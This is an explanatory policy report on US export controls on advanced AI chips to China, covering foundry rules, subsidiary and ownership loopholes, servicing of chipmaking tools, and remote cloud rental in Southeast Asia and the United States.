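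Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion if Patel's estimate of $500 million is right. About a year later, the committee still described the penalty as "potential". BIS did act against Sophgo, adding it to the Entity List in January 2025. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 BIS sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

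### The January 2025 foundry rule

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. BIS admitted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that this was inadequate, because chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds and a foundry's contract might forbid it to examine the customer's design. Even with the design file, the foundry could struggle to work out the chip's speed.

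A customer could also order dies that each fell below the control thresholds and pay a different company to package them into a controlled processor. Suppose a processor with a TPP of 6,000 consists of four identical dies. Each die has a TPP of 1,500, just under the lowest 3A090 threshold of 1,600. The finished processor is well above the 4,800 limit, but the foundry that made the dies may never see it.

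These gaps led BIS to reverse the burden of proof for foundries and packaging companies. BIS presumes that a logic chip (a processor, not memory) belongs in 3A090.a if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with the three-dimensional transistors that such processes use. The original rule gave the companies three ways to rebut this presumption.

BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers could be "authorised" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no Chinese parent and agreed to supply information for the foundry's quarterly reports to BIS. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has also had to apply for approved status, and its authorisation expires 180 days after it applies.

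The foundry itself can package the chip outside China and other D:5 countries and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the product contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

**Packaging by an approved company.** Any of 24 approved companies can package the chip and attest to the same limits.

The transistor count is an estimate that the foundry can check:

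Approximated transistor count = die area × transistors per square millimetre for the manufacturing process

The transistor count for a finished product includes every die in the package, so dividing a processor into smaller dies doesn't reduce it. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a package reaches the 30 billion limit with about 330 square millimetres of silicon. The older 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million. At that density, even the largest die that standard equipment can print would hold only about 25 billion transistors, so only packages with several dies can reach the limit.

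The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders, or at least made them much harder to disguise. As a Chinese company, Sophgo couldn't have become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed a trustworthy attestation about the finished package.

The foundry due diligence rule also affects many products unrelated to AI. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas point out that a foundry may be unable to export an ordinary 16-nanometre chip if it can't get a reliable attestation. They cite reports that TSMC had halted orders for chips packaged in China, even at plants owned by approved companies. They also doubt that BIS has the staff and systems to check what foundries report.

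The House committee argued that the rule was too lenient because a Chinese designer could stay just below the transistor limit, leave out HBM and still get an AI chip that exceeded the 3A090 performance limits. BIS thought such a chip "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI processor. Nvidia's L4 suggests that the committee has a point about the later limits. The L4 is a 3A090.a chip, but it has no HBM and about 35.8 billion transistors. A similar chip from an unknown designer would be just over the limit in 2027 and comfortably under it in 2029. But passing the transistor test would only rebut the presumption. The chip would still belong in 3A090.a, and a foundry that knew how fast it was would still need a licence to send it to China.

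### How the November 2026 rule narrows the exceptions

The November 2026 rule, better known for its controls on remote access, also reduced the ways to rebut the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to oversee companies from certain countries when they use advanced chip factories in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects chip designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, and its effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

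이 (2026) reports in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*) that the attestations by foundries and packaging companies no longer count for designers with a base or parent in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting designs to stay under the transistor limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

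| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised | No presumption | No presumption |
| Chinese, or with a Chinese parent | Transistor test | No way to rebut the presumption |
| Independent company in Malaysia | Transistor test, or approval by BIS | Approval by BIS |
| Unapproved company in a country outside the listed groups | Transistor test, or approval by BIS | No change |

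The second row follows from combining the two rules, since BIS doesn't accept companies headquartered in D:5 countries as approved or authorised designers. Taken literally, the rules now require a foundry to treat every advanced logic die for a Chinese designer as a data-centre AI chip, even if the die is for a phone or a car. BIS can still grant licences for such products, but the foundry has to apply.

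This achieves most of what the House committee wanted for Chinese designers. It also affects legitimate companies, because small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor test. ETNews expects Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies to suffer. Ownership remains the weak point, because a front company in an unlisted country can still use the transistor test if the foundry doesn't discover its Chinese parent.

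### Parts and servicing for chipmaking machines

China can also make the dies itself if it has the right machines. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The United States and the Netherlands have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, but ASML sold China many of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The House committee found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

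These machines need replacement parts, software updates and regular repairs for years after delivery. The EAR may treat such support differently from the original sale, for several reasons:

- A spare part has its own classification. Some entries cover parts "specially designed" for a controlled machine, but a lens mount or motor with wider uses may fall under a less restricted entry or under EAR99.
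- Many restrictions depend on the factory. The same part may need a licence for a plant that makes advanced chips and not for one that makes older chips.
- A repair may involve no export at all, if the engineer is already in China and the parts come from a second-hand machine. Separate restrictions can cover US citizens and US technology, but a Chinese engineer using local parts may fall outside them.

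BIS has kept revising its rules to deal with parts. The January 2025 rule added controls on items that help a DUV machine print finer features or align successive layers more accurately, because the existing entries for specially designed components missed some of them. BIS also corrected its definition of an advanced memory chip, which determines which memory factories face the strictest controls. The previous definition, published six weeks earlier, was based on a theoretical industry roadmap and missed some chips that factories were making. The new definition raised the limit on memory cell size from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres.

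In other cases BIS has used a part to control the whole machine. It found that restricted Chinese companies were buying foreign-made chipmaking tools that depended on chips made with American technology. Since December 2024, a single such chip can bring certain foreign tools under the EAR when they are going to China or to particular Chinese companies. When the buyer is one of those companies, BIS presumes that any chip in the tool was made with American technology. Exemptions cover exports from several allied countries that have their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The December 2024 rule also made clear that software keys, which unlock functions in a machine or program, are controlled in the same way as the product they unlock. A supplier therefore can't avoid a licence by shipping a restricted product locked and sending the key later.

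The clearest example of the servicing problem is a December 2025 *Financial Times* report, recounted by the House committee, that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML DUV machines with second-hand components and engineers from outside firms. The upgrades were enough to sustain production of 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI. If the report is accurate, restricted factories gained capability without buying new restricted machines. Whether anyone broke US law would depend on where each part came from, who installed it and which factory received it.

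US officials would struggle to find out. Inspections in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors. The committee wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would extend restrictions on key tools to all of China and state explicitly that servicing a controlled machine in an advanced Chinese factory is a violation, even if the original sale was lawful.

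### How firm the evidence is

The physical evidence is strongest for the dies. TechInsights found TSMC silicon inside Huawei's processors, and it almost certainly got there despite the 2020 restrictions. The matching design and the government's decision to list Sophgo are good evidence of the company's role, but Sophgo denies it and no court has ruled. The number of dies is still an estimate.

The accounts of recovered memory and upgraded ASML machines come from news organisations and one research firm. They are plausible, and the legal distinctions they describe are real, but outsiders can't check most of the details. The Decoder also reports a claim, sourced only to SemiAnalysis, that Huawei still uses shell companies to have TSMC make ordinary data-centre processors and networking chips.

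The transistor-limit problem is so far only a legal possibility. The House committee derived it from the wording of the foundry rule and didn't name any chip made that way.

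## How does buying through a subsidiary change who the buyer is?

A company can also change the buyer instead of the hardware. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia is a separate legal person with a Malaysian address, and it can order chips in its own name. Whether the sale still needs a US licence depends on the kind of export control.

### Country, name and headquarters

Suppose a Chinese technology company wanted a thousand H100s in early 2024 and ordered them through a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, for use in Malaysia.

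Destination controls depend on where the chips are going. In 2024 an H100 needed a licence on this ground for China but not for Malaysia, so a Chinese company could avoid this requirement by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary. The requirement would apply again if the subsidiary later sent the chips to its parent in China, because that would be a reexport.

The Entity List applies to the entities it names, and BIS treats a separately incorporated subsidiary as a different legal person from its parent. Listing the parent therefore doesn't automatically restrict the subsidiary. A branch office shares the parent's listing because it has no separate legal existence. The restrictions also apply when a subsidiary buys on behalf of a listed parent, since the parent is the real end user.

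Under the headquarters test, the subsidiary makes no difference. Its ultimate parent is in China, so the H100s need a licence wherever they go outside the United States.

If a subsidiary openly states who owns it, its purchase can be lawful avoidance under the destination and Entity List controls. Under the headquarters test, an exporter who ships to it without a licence violates the EAR even if everyone involved was candid. The legality of a sale can therefore depend on whether the test was in force on that date, and between May 2025 and May 2026 people disagreed about whether it was.

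### How the headquarters test moved

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS put it in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, among the controls on end users. It covered the strongest chips (3A090.a), the middle tier (3A090.b) and computers containing either.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for ".a" chips. The separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China then looked redundant for those chips, and BIS moved it into the new worldwide requirement in § 742.6. The separate requirement continued to cover ".b" chips.

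Exporters didn't have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but didn't say clearly what this meant for the older requirement that the rule now contained. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, even described the rule as "formally rescinded", which didn't happen until November 2026.

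On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test had applied all along because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's decision not to enforce that rule covered only sales to buyers with neither a headquarters nor an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS again described the test as existing law in the November 2026 rule.

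### Was there a gap?

BIS has the better argument on the text of the regulations. It never repealed the requirement, and announcing that an agency won't enforce a regulation doesn't repeal it. Greenberg Traurig likewise concluded that the 2025 announcement had changed none of the licence requirements that existed before that year.

But the requirement BIS was still enforcing and the one it had promised not to enforce were in the same paragraph, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). An exporter had to know where the paragraph had come from to tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig described "industry-wide confusion" that could have led to inadvertent violations, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described an ambiguity that the guidance resolved. A company facing a penalty for a sale in that year could argue that BIS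 had never given it fair warning.

Under the looser reading, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have been free to buy Nvidia's best processors but would still have needed a licence or licence exception for weaker ones, because the ".b" chips had stayed in § 744.23. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, but badly drafted rules sometimes have unintended results.

An unsigned paper dated two days before the guidance was circulating in Washington. It claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters, who saw a copy. A BIS spokesperson told them the agency was clarifying requirements "in place since 2023", but Reuters' first report, carried in NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), described a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created. Bloomberg reported that administration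 officials spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had left a loophole, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

Critics blamed BIS but disagreed about what it had done wrong. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, said BIS had to issue the guidance because it had not been enforcing some of its controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, went further in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), taking the guidance as a sign that American firms had sold chips illicitly. The sales were illicit only if the rule already covered them, in which case there was no legal loophole. BIS's own position implies that any unlicensed sales that year were violations, which it either missed or let pass.

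The guidance is evidence only that exporters had been asking whether such sales were allowed, not that any took place. Reuters reported an estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had shipped that year, but it came from a single anonymous industry source.

McGuire also pointed out that the guidance didn't clarify whether BIS was enforcing the extra checks on chip orders placed with the foundry TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026). If it wasn't, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary might have been able to order chips of its own design as well as buy Nvidia's.

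### What existing data centres could keep doing

General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use, store, dispose of or service an item they know was exported in violation of the EAR. Once BIS had said the headquarters test had always been in force, an operator who had bought chips without a licence and already installed them abroad might have had to switch them off.

BIS therefore said that the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips. The relief lasts "until further notice" and doesn't cover new purchases. BIS offered no amnesty to the companies that had made the original sales. Instead it referred readers to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty.

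### Subsidiaries of listed companies

For years BIS added a listed company's subsidiaries to the Entity List one at a time. A company can set up a new subsidiary much faster than BIS can investigate and list it.

The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, replaced this with an automatic test. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule extends Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. BIS adds their stakes together, so two listed companies with 30 and 25 percent would be enough. Stakes held by an unlisted company also count if that company is restricted because of who owns it.

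The test therefore works one level at a time. Suppose a listed company owns part of a holding company in Singapore, which owns part of a server business in Malaysia, and no other listed company is involved.

| Listed company's share of the holding company | Holding company's share of the server business | Listed company's indirect share | Is the server business restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% × 50% = 30% | Yes |
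| 49% | 100% | 49% × 100% = 49% | No |

In the 60 percent case, the listed company's stake in the holding company is over the limit, so the holding company becomes restricted. The holding company owns half of the server business, so the server business becomes restricted as well. In the 49 percent case, the stake is just under the limit, so no restriction passes down to the server business, even though the listed company's indirect share of it is larger than in the 60 percent case.

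A Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Chinese company already needs a licence for advanced AI chips under the headquarters test. The Affiliates Rule therefore matters more for everything else that is subject to the EAR, such as ordinary processors, networking equipment and spare parts for chipmaking machines. It would also apply to the affiliates of listed companies headquartered outside China.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025. The restrictions were due to return automatically a year later, but a few days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS has to list a subsidiary by name for Entity List restrictions to apply to it.

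BIS gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported it as part of the trade truce with Beijing. China's Commerce Ministry announced a matching step on 9 November, suspending its own export controls on 16 US entities for another two months and linking the decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The two governments are thus now bargaining over a rule meant to close a gap in the Entity List.

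### Aivres and sales inside the United States

The most detailed public case concerns Aivres, a server maker in California. Its Chinese affiliate, the server company Inspur Group, has been on the Entity List since 2023, but Aivres is not. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* investigation, published in September 2026 and based on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. The investigation found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers.

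Inspur renamed its California business Aivres after the 2023 listing but kept the same staff and offices, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). IANS writes that the servers were "diverted to China". Pao writes that Chinese firms used them in Southeast Asia, which is legally very different because moving the servers to China would have needed a licence. An Nvidia spokesman said the company doesn't support diversion and sells only to well-known partners who work with it to comply with the controls.

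Aivres could buy the chips because a sale inside the United States is not an export. The headquarters test doesn't change this, since BIS's guidance limits it to "all destinations outside the United States". Nvidia would therefore need no licence to supply Aivres in California even if Aivres's ultimate parent were in China, but it might need one to deliver the same chips to an Aivres factory in Taiwan.

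Aivres is exporting when it ships the servers abroad, so it has to work out whether it needs a licence. The headquarters test applies to the recipient of the goods, not the sender. Before November 2026, a sale to an independent Indonesian buyer with no Chinese parent would have triggered neither that test nor a destination control, and Chinese customers could then rent the machines from that buyer. Since 19 November 2026, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also needed a licence, though Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent.

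BIS would also have trouble putting Aivres on the Entity List. The Export Control Reform Act provides for a list of "foreign persons", and a company incorporated in the United States generally isn't one. In March 2025 BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the list, five in China and one in Taiwan. BIS could still try to restrict Aivres's shipments with an "is informed" letter.

Even the Affiliates Rule might not have covered Aivres. According to PC Gamer, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Inspur owned one-third of Aivres's parent company, as part of an investigation into how 2,300 Nvidia chips reportedly reached a Chinese AI company through an Indonesian telecoms provider. The rule's threshold is 50 percent, so if that figure is right, the rule would apply only if other listed companies owned at least another 17 percent or so. BIS also described the rule as dealing with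 listed companies' "foreign affiliates", and Aivres may not count as one because it is a US company.

CBS News found at least two Chinese-owned companies in California buying Nvidia's most advanced chips (Boswell, 2026, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*). They include Aivres and RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Nvidia classes its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026). Both companies are Nvidia partners, and some of the chips were later leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips*), and the domestic sales themselves look lawful under the rules at the time.

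### What ownership tests miss

A shareholder with a one-third stake can control a company if the other shareholders are passive or friendly. The Affiliates Rule treated a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that called for more checks by the exporter, but not as grounds for restricting the sale.

A company can control a buyer without owning shares in it. A buyer with no Chinese owners may still depend on one Chinese customer that pays in advance, chooses the hardware and commits to using all of it. An exporter who checks only the share register would miss this. Chinese internet companies know this kind of arrangement well, because many of them use contracts to give foreign investors an interest in businesses that Chinese law doesn't let foreigners own.

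The register may also name people who hold shares for someone else. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, traced the company to a web of ultimate owners but could say only that they "may have ties" to China. The headquarters test is also hard to apply if the owners are individuals, since there may be no parent company to locate.

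BIS doesn't have to prove who owns a company if it lists that company directly, as it did when it put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. McGuire said the listing had "ZERO effect" because BIS had omitted a key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

People can also leave a listed company and start a new one that has no ownership link to it. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, gives the example of Nettrix, which managers from the Chinese server maker Sugon founded after the US put Sugon on the Entity List. Nettrix became one of China's largest makers of AI servers and worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. BIS listed Sugon in June 2019 and Nettrix in March 2025. Because it was in China, Nettrix still needed a licence for advanced AI chips, but for most of that time it could buy many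 less restricted products that Sugon couldn't.

The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by requiring data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This check covers more than shareholdings, but the licence requirement still depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Discovering that such a person controls a customer by contract therefore does not necessarily trigger that requirement.

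### Screening costs and China's objection

An ownership test is much harder for exporters to apply than a check of a name against the Entity List, which software can do in seconds. The exporter has to find out who owns the customer, who owns those owners, and whether any of it has changed since the last order. In many places the records are private or out of date. Exporters can face civil penalties for honest mistakes, so they have reason to turn away customers whose ownership they can't establish, including innocent ones.

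BIS estimated that suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications, at 29.7 minutes each, or about 121 hours of paperwork nationwide. The estimate leaves out the work of investigating customers who turn out not to need a licence, which is probably most of the work of complying with the rule.

The objection is strongest for distributors who sell cheap parts to thousands of customers, and much weaker for sellers of advanced AI chips. The Indonesian order in the *Wall Street Journal* report was for 32 racks, which would have been worth nearly $100 million at roughly $3 million a rack. A seller can afford to investigate a buyer that size thoroughly. Crowell & Moring already advises exporters of these chips to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners.

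China objects to the reach of these rules. Under the headquarters test, a Taiwanese factory may need US permission to supply a Malaysian company because that company's parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, even if no American is involved in the sale. The US answers that the chips exist only because of American technology, so it may set conditions on who gets them. When the Affiliates Rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry condemned it as an abuse of export controls. The following month, the ministry announced its own 50 percent ownership test and controls on some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended both under the truce. Beijing therefore seems to object less to extraterritorial controls in general than to being their target.

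## How has renting computing power abroad given access without an export?

The headquarters test applies to whoever receives the chips, but a company can use chips without receiving them by renting computing power from a cloud provider. The customer uploads data and programs, the provider's chips run the programs, and the customer downloads the results, which may include a finished AI model. The chips stay in the data centre under the provider's control. From 2009, BIS treated this as a service rather than an export, and the rental itself usually needed no licence.

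### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, an older way of sharing work among many machines. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore didn't have to ask about their customers' nationality. If a customer exported the results of its computing, BIS would not normally treat the provider as the exporter.

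The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to software five years later. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that no software is exported when a foreign customer uses a program on an American server without downloading it. However, BIS acknowledged that the exchange of data might involve an export of technology.

The opinions covered only the service. The chips still had to reach the data centre lawfully, and BIS listed several other limits in the 2009 letter:

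- Sending a customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and advice, could be an export in its own right.
- An American provider needed a licence for any service that it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability.
- Treasury Department sanctions could separately restrict services to particular people and places.
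- Conditions attached to the hardware could restrict who used it. One licence exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS dropped that bar for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a user had reached.

In May 2025 BIS added a warning that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese-headquartered company, to be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover training ordinary commercial models.

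Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, noted that the EAR did not directly address cloud computing, so companies had to rely on BIS's letters. But BIS had warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company that wrote to BIS had described a service in which customers shared a changing pool of machines and the provider couldn't see what they were running. If a Chinese AI company instead reserves thousands of identifiable chips for several years, BIS's main reasoning still applies, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. However, the provider can hardly claim not to know who is using which machine.

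### From the chip seller to the Chinese tenant

Companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them to data-centre operators, directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). The company that rents out the computing power may lease space in someone else's building. Before 19 November 2026, each of these parties had different obligations.

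| Party | What it supplies | Main US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Processors | A licence for exports to restricted places or buyers, but not for a sale inside the United States |
| Server maker | Complete servers | The same checks on the destination, the buyer and the end use |
| Data-centre owner | Space, power and cooling | No licence for the lease, but General Prohibition Ten if it knew the servers had arrived unlawfully |
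| Cloud operator | Computing time | Usually no licence for the rental, but one to send the servers to China or hand them to a Chinese-headquartered company |
| Chinese tenant | Payment, data and programs | Usually no licence to use the chips remotely, but one to take possession of them |

The headquarters test applied when the servers reached a cloud operator with a Chinese parent, but it usually didn't apply if only the tenant was Chinese.

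The *Wall Street Journal* traced an Indonesian order through Aivres, the California server maker. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the tenant was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips to train AI for finance and science. That number fits the reported order of 32 racks, which hold 72 chips each, or 2,304 in total. On the published facts, neither the sale to Aivres, the export to an Indonesian telecoms company nor the rental clearly needed a licence.

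The opinions are usually taken to mean that export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the hardware itself would have needed a licence. The law firm Wiley reads them this way in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS might still argue, against this reading, that a tenant who reserves a whole cluster for years is effectively the cluster's end user, which would make the deal look like an in-country transfer.

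Chip sellers also had few ways to find out who was renting the servers. In 2024, Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to check that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to a report in The Information that Fortune cited. Such an audit can show that a server is missing, but not who is logging in to it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, is the largest well-documented case. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its new Malaysian subsidiary then bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Most of the chips came from the US branch of a sanctioned Chinese company, which Senator Cotton's office identified as Inspur in an October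 2025 letter. The office put the purchases at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales.

Three allegations about Megaspeed have become mixed together. The first is that it rented chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to customers in China, including Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. That was not necessarily illegal. The second is that a Chinese company was behind Megaspeed, in which case its purchases needed licences under the headquarters test. The third and most serious is that chips went on to China. According to the letter, US officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Boxed chips aren't serving tenants, but they may be waiting for installation. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion.

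US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and made an in-person check in Singapore with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

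Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department has since allowed. But Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

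These discrepancies suggest that Nvidia either didn't know where many of its chips were or didn't give Washington a full account. They don't prove that anyone smuggled 50,000 chips. Nvidia's ban was a company decision, and servers can pass through other sellers. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, it probably didn't need a US licence to bring the November shipment into Malaysia.

### Large Chinese tenants in Malaysia, Japan and Thailand

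Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they used remotely in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. In Japan, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. By the TPP figures given earlier, those chips have about 17 times the computing power of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3.

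Even INF Tech's cluster of 2,300 chips has about two and a half times as much computing power as the one DeepSeek used to train one of the strongest open models of 2024. Tan argues that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one, which is probably right for the largest models of 2026.

Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and bring the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. BIS had one control on model weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced it. The engineers could therefore get much of what they wanted from the controlled hardware without taking it out of Malaysia.

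In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark scores came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of also accessing such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), the official hadn't coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department.

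A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began a review to list the countries from which smugglers moved chips into China and, separately, the countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual because remote use was generally still legal. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved a draft rule that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

### Data centres in the United States

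A Chinese company could also rent from a data centre in Virginia. BIS has fewer ways to restrict this, because an American cloud company that buys chips for use in the United States isn't exporting anything. When chips go abroad, BIS can require a licence and set conditions on who may use them remotely, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. But until that November, many sales to Malaysia needed no licence, so BIS often couldn't set such conditions.

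There is much less public information about Chinese companies renting computing power inside the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens, but that the companies prefer third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report on those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was made under a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, not under the EAR, and identifying a customer would not by itself have stopped the rental. More than two years later, Tan wrote that the government had taken few steps to close either the domestic or the foreign route.

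Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, providers could presumably still choose not to look closely at their customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

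The Remote Access Security Act would go much further by extending the Export Control Reform Act to remote access. BIS could then require licences for the service itself, whether the data centre was in Malaysia or Virginia, and penalise providers that broke the rules. The bill wouldn't ban any rentals on its own, since BIS would first have to write regulations.

The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In January 2026 the House passed a revised bill by 369 to 22. The Senate still hadn't passed it in August, according to Stanciuc, and the bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

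BIS's November 2026 rule lets it restrict some rentals abroad without the bill, by controlling the hardware. That method doesn't work for chips that never leave the United States, so the bill would still add to BIS's powers.

### Should rental stay open?

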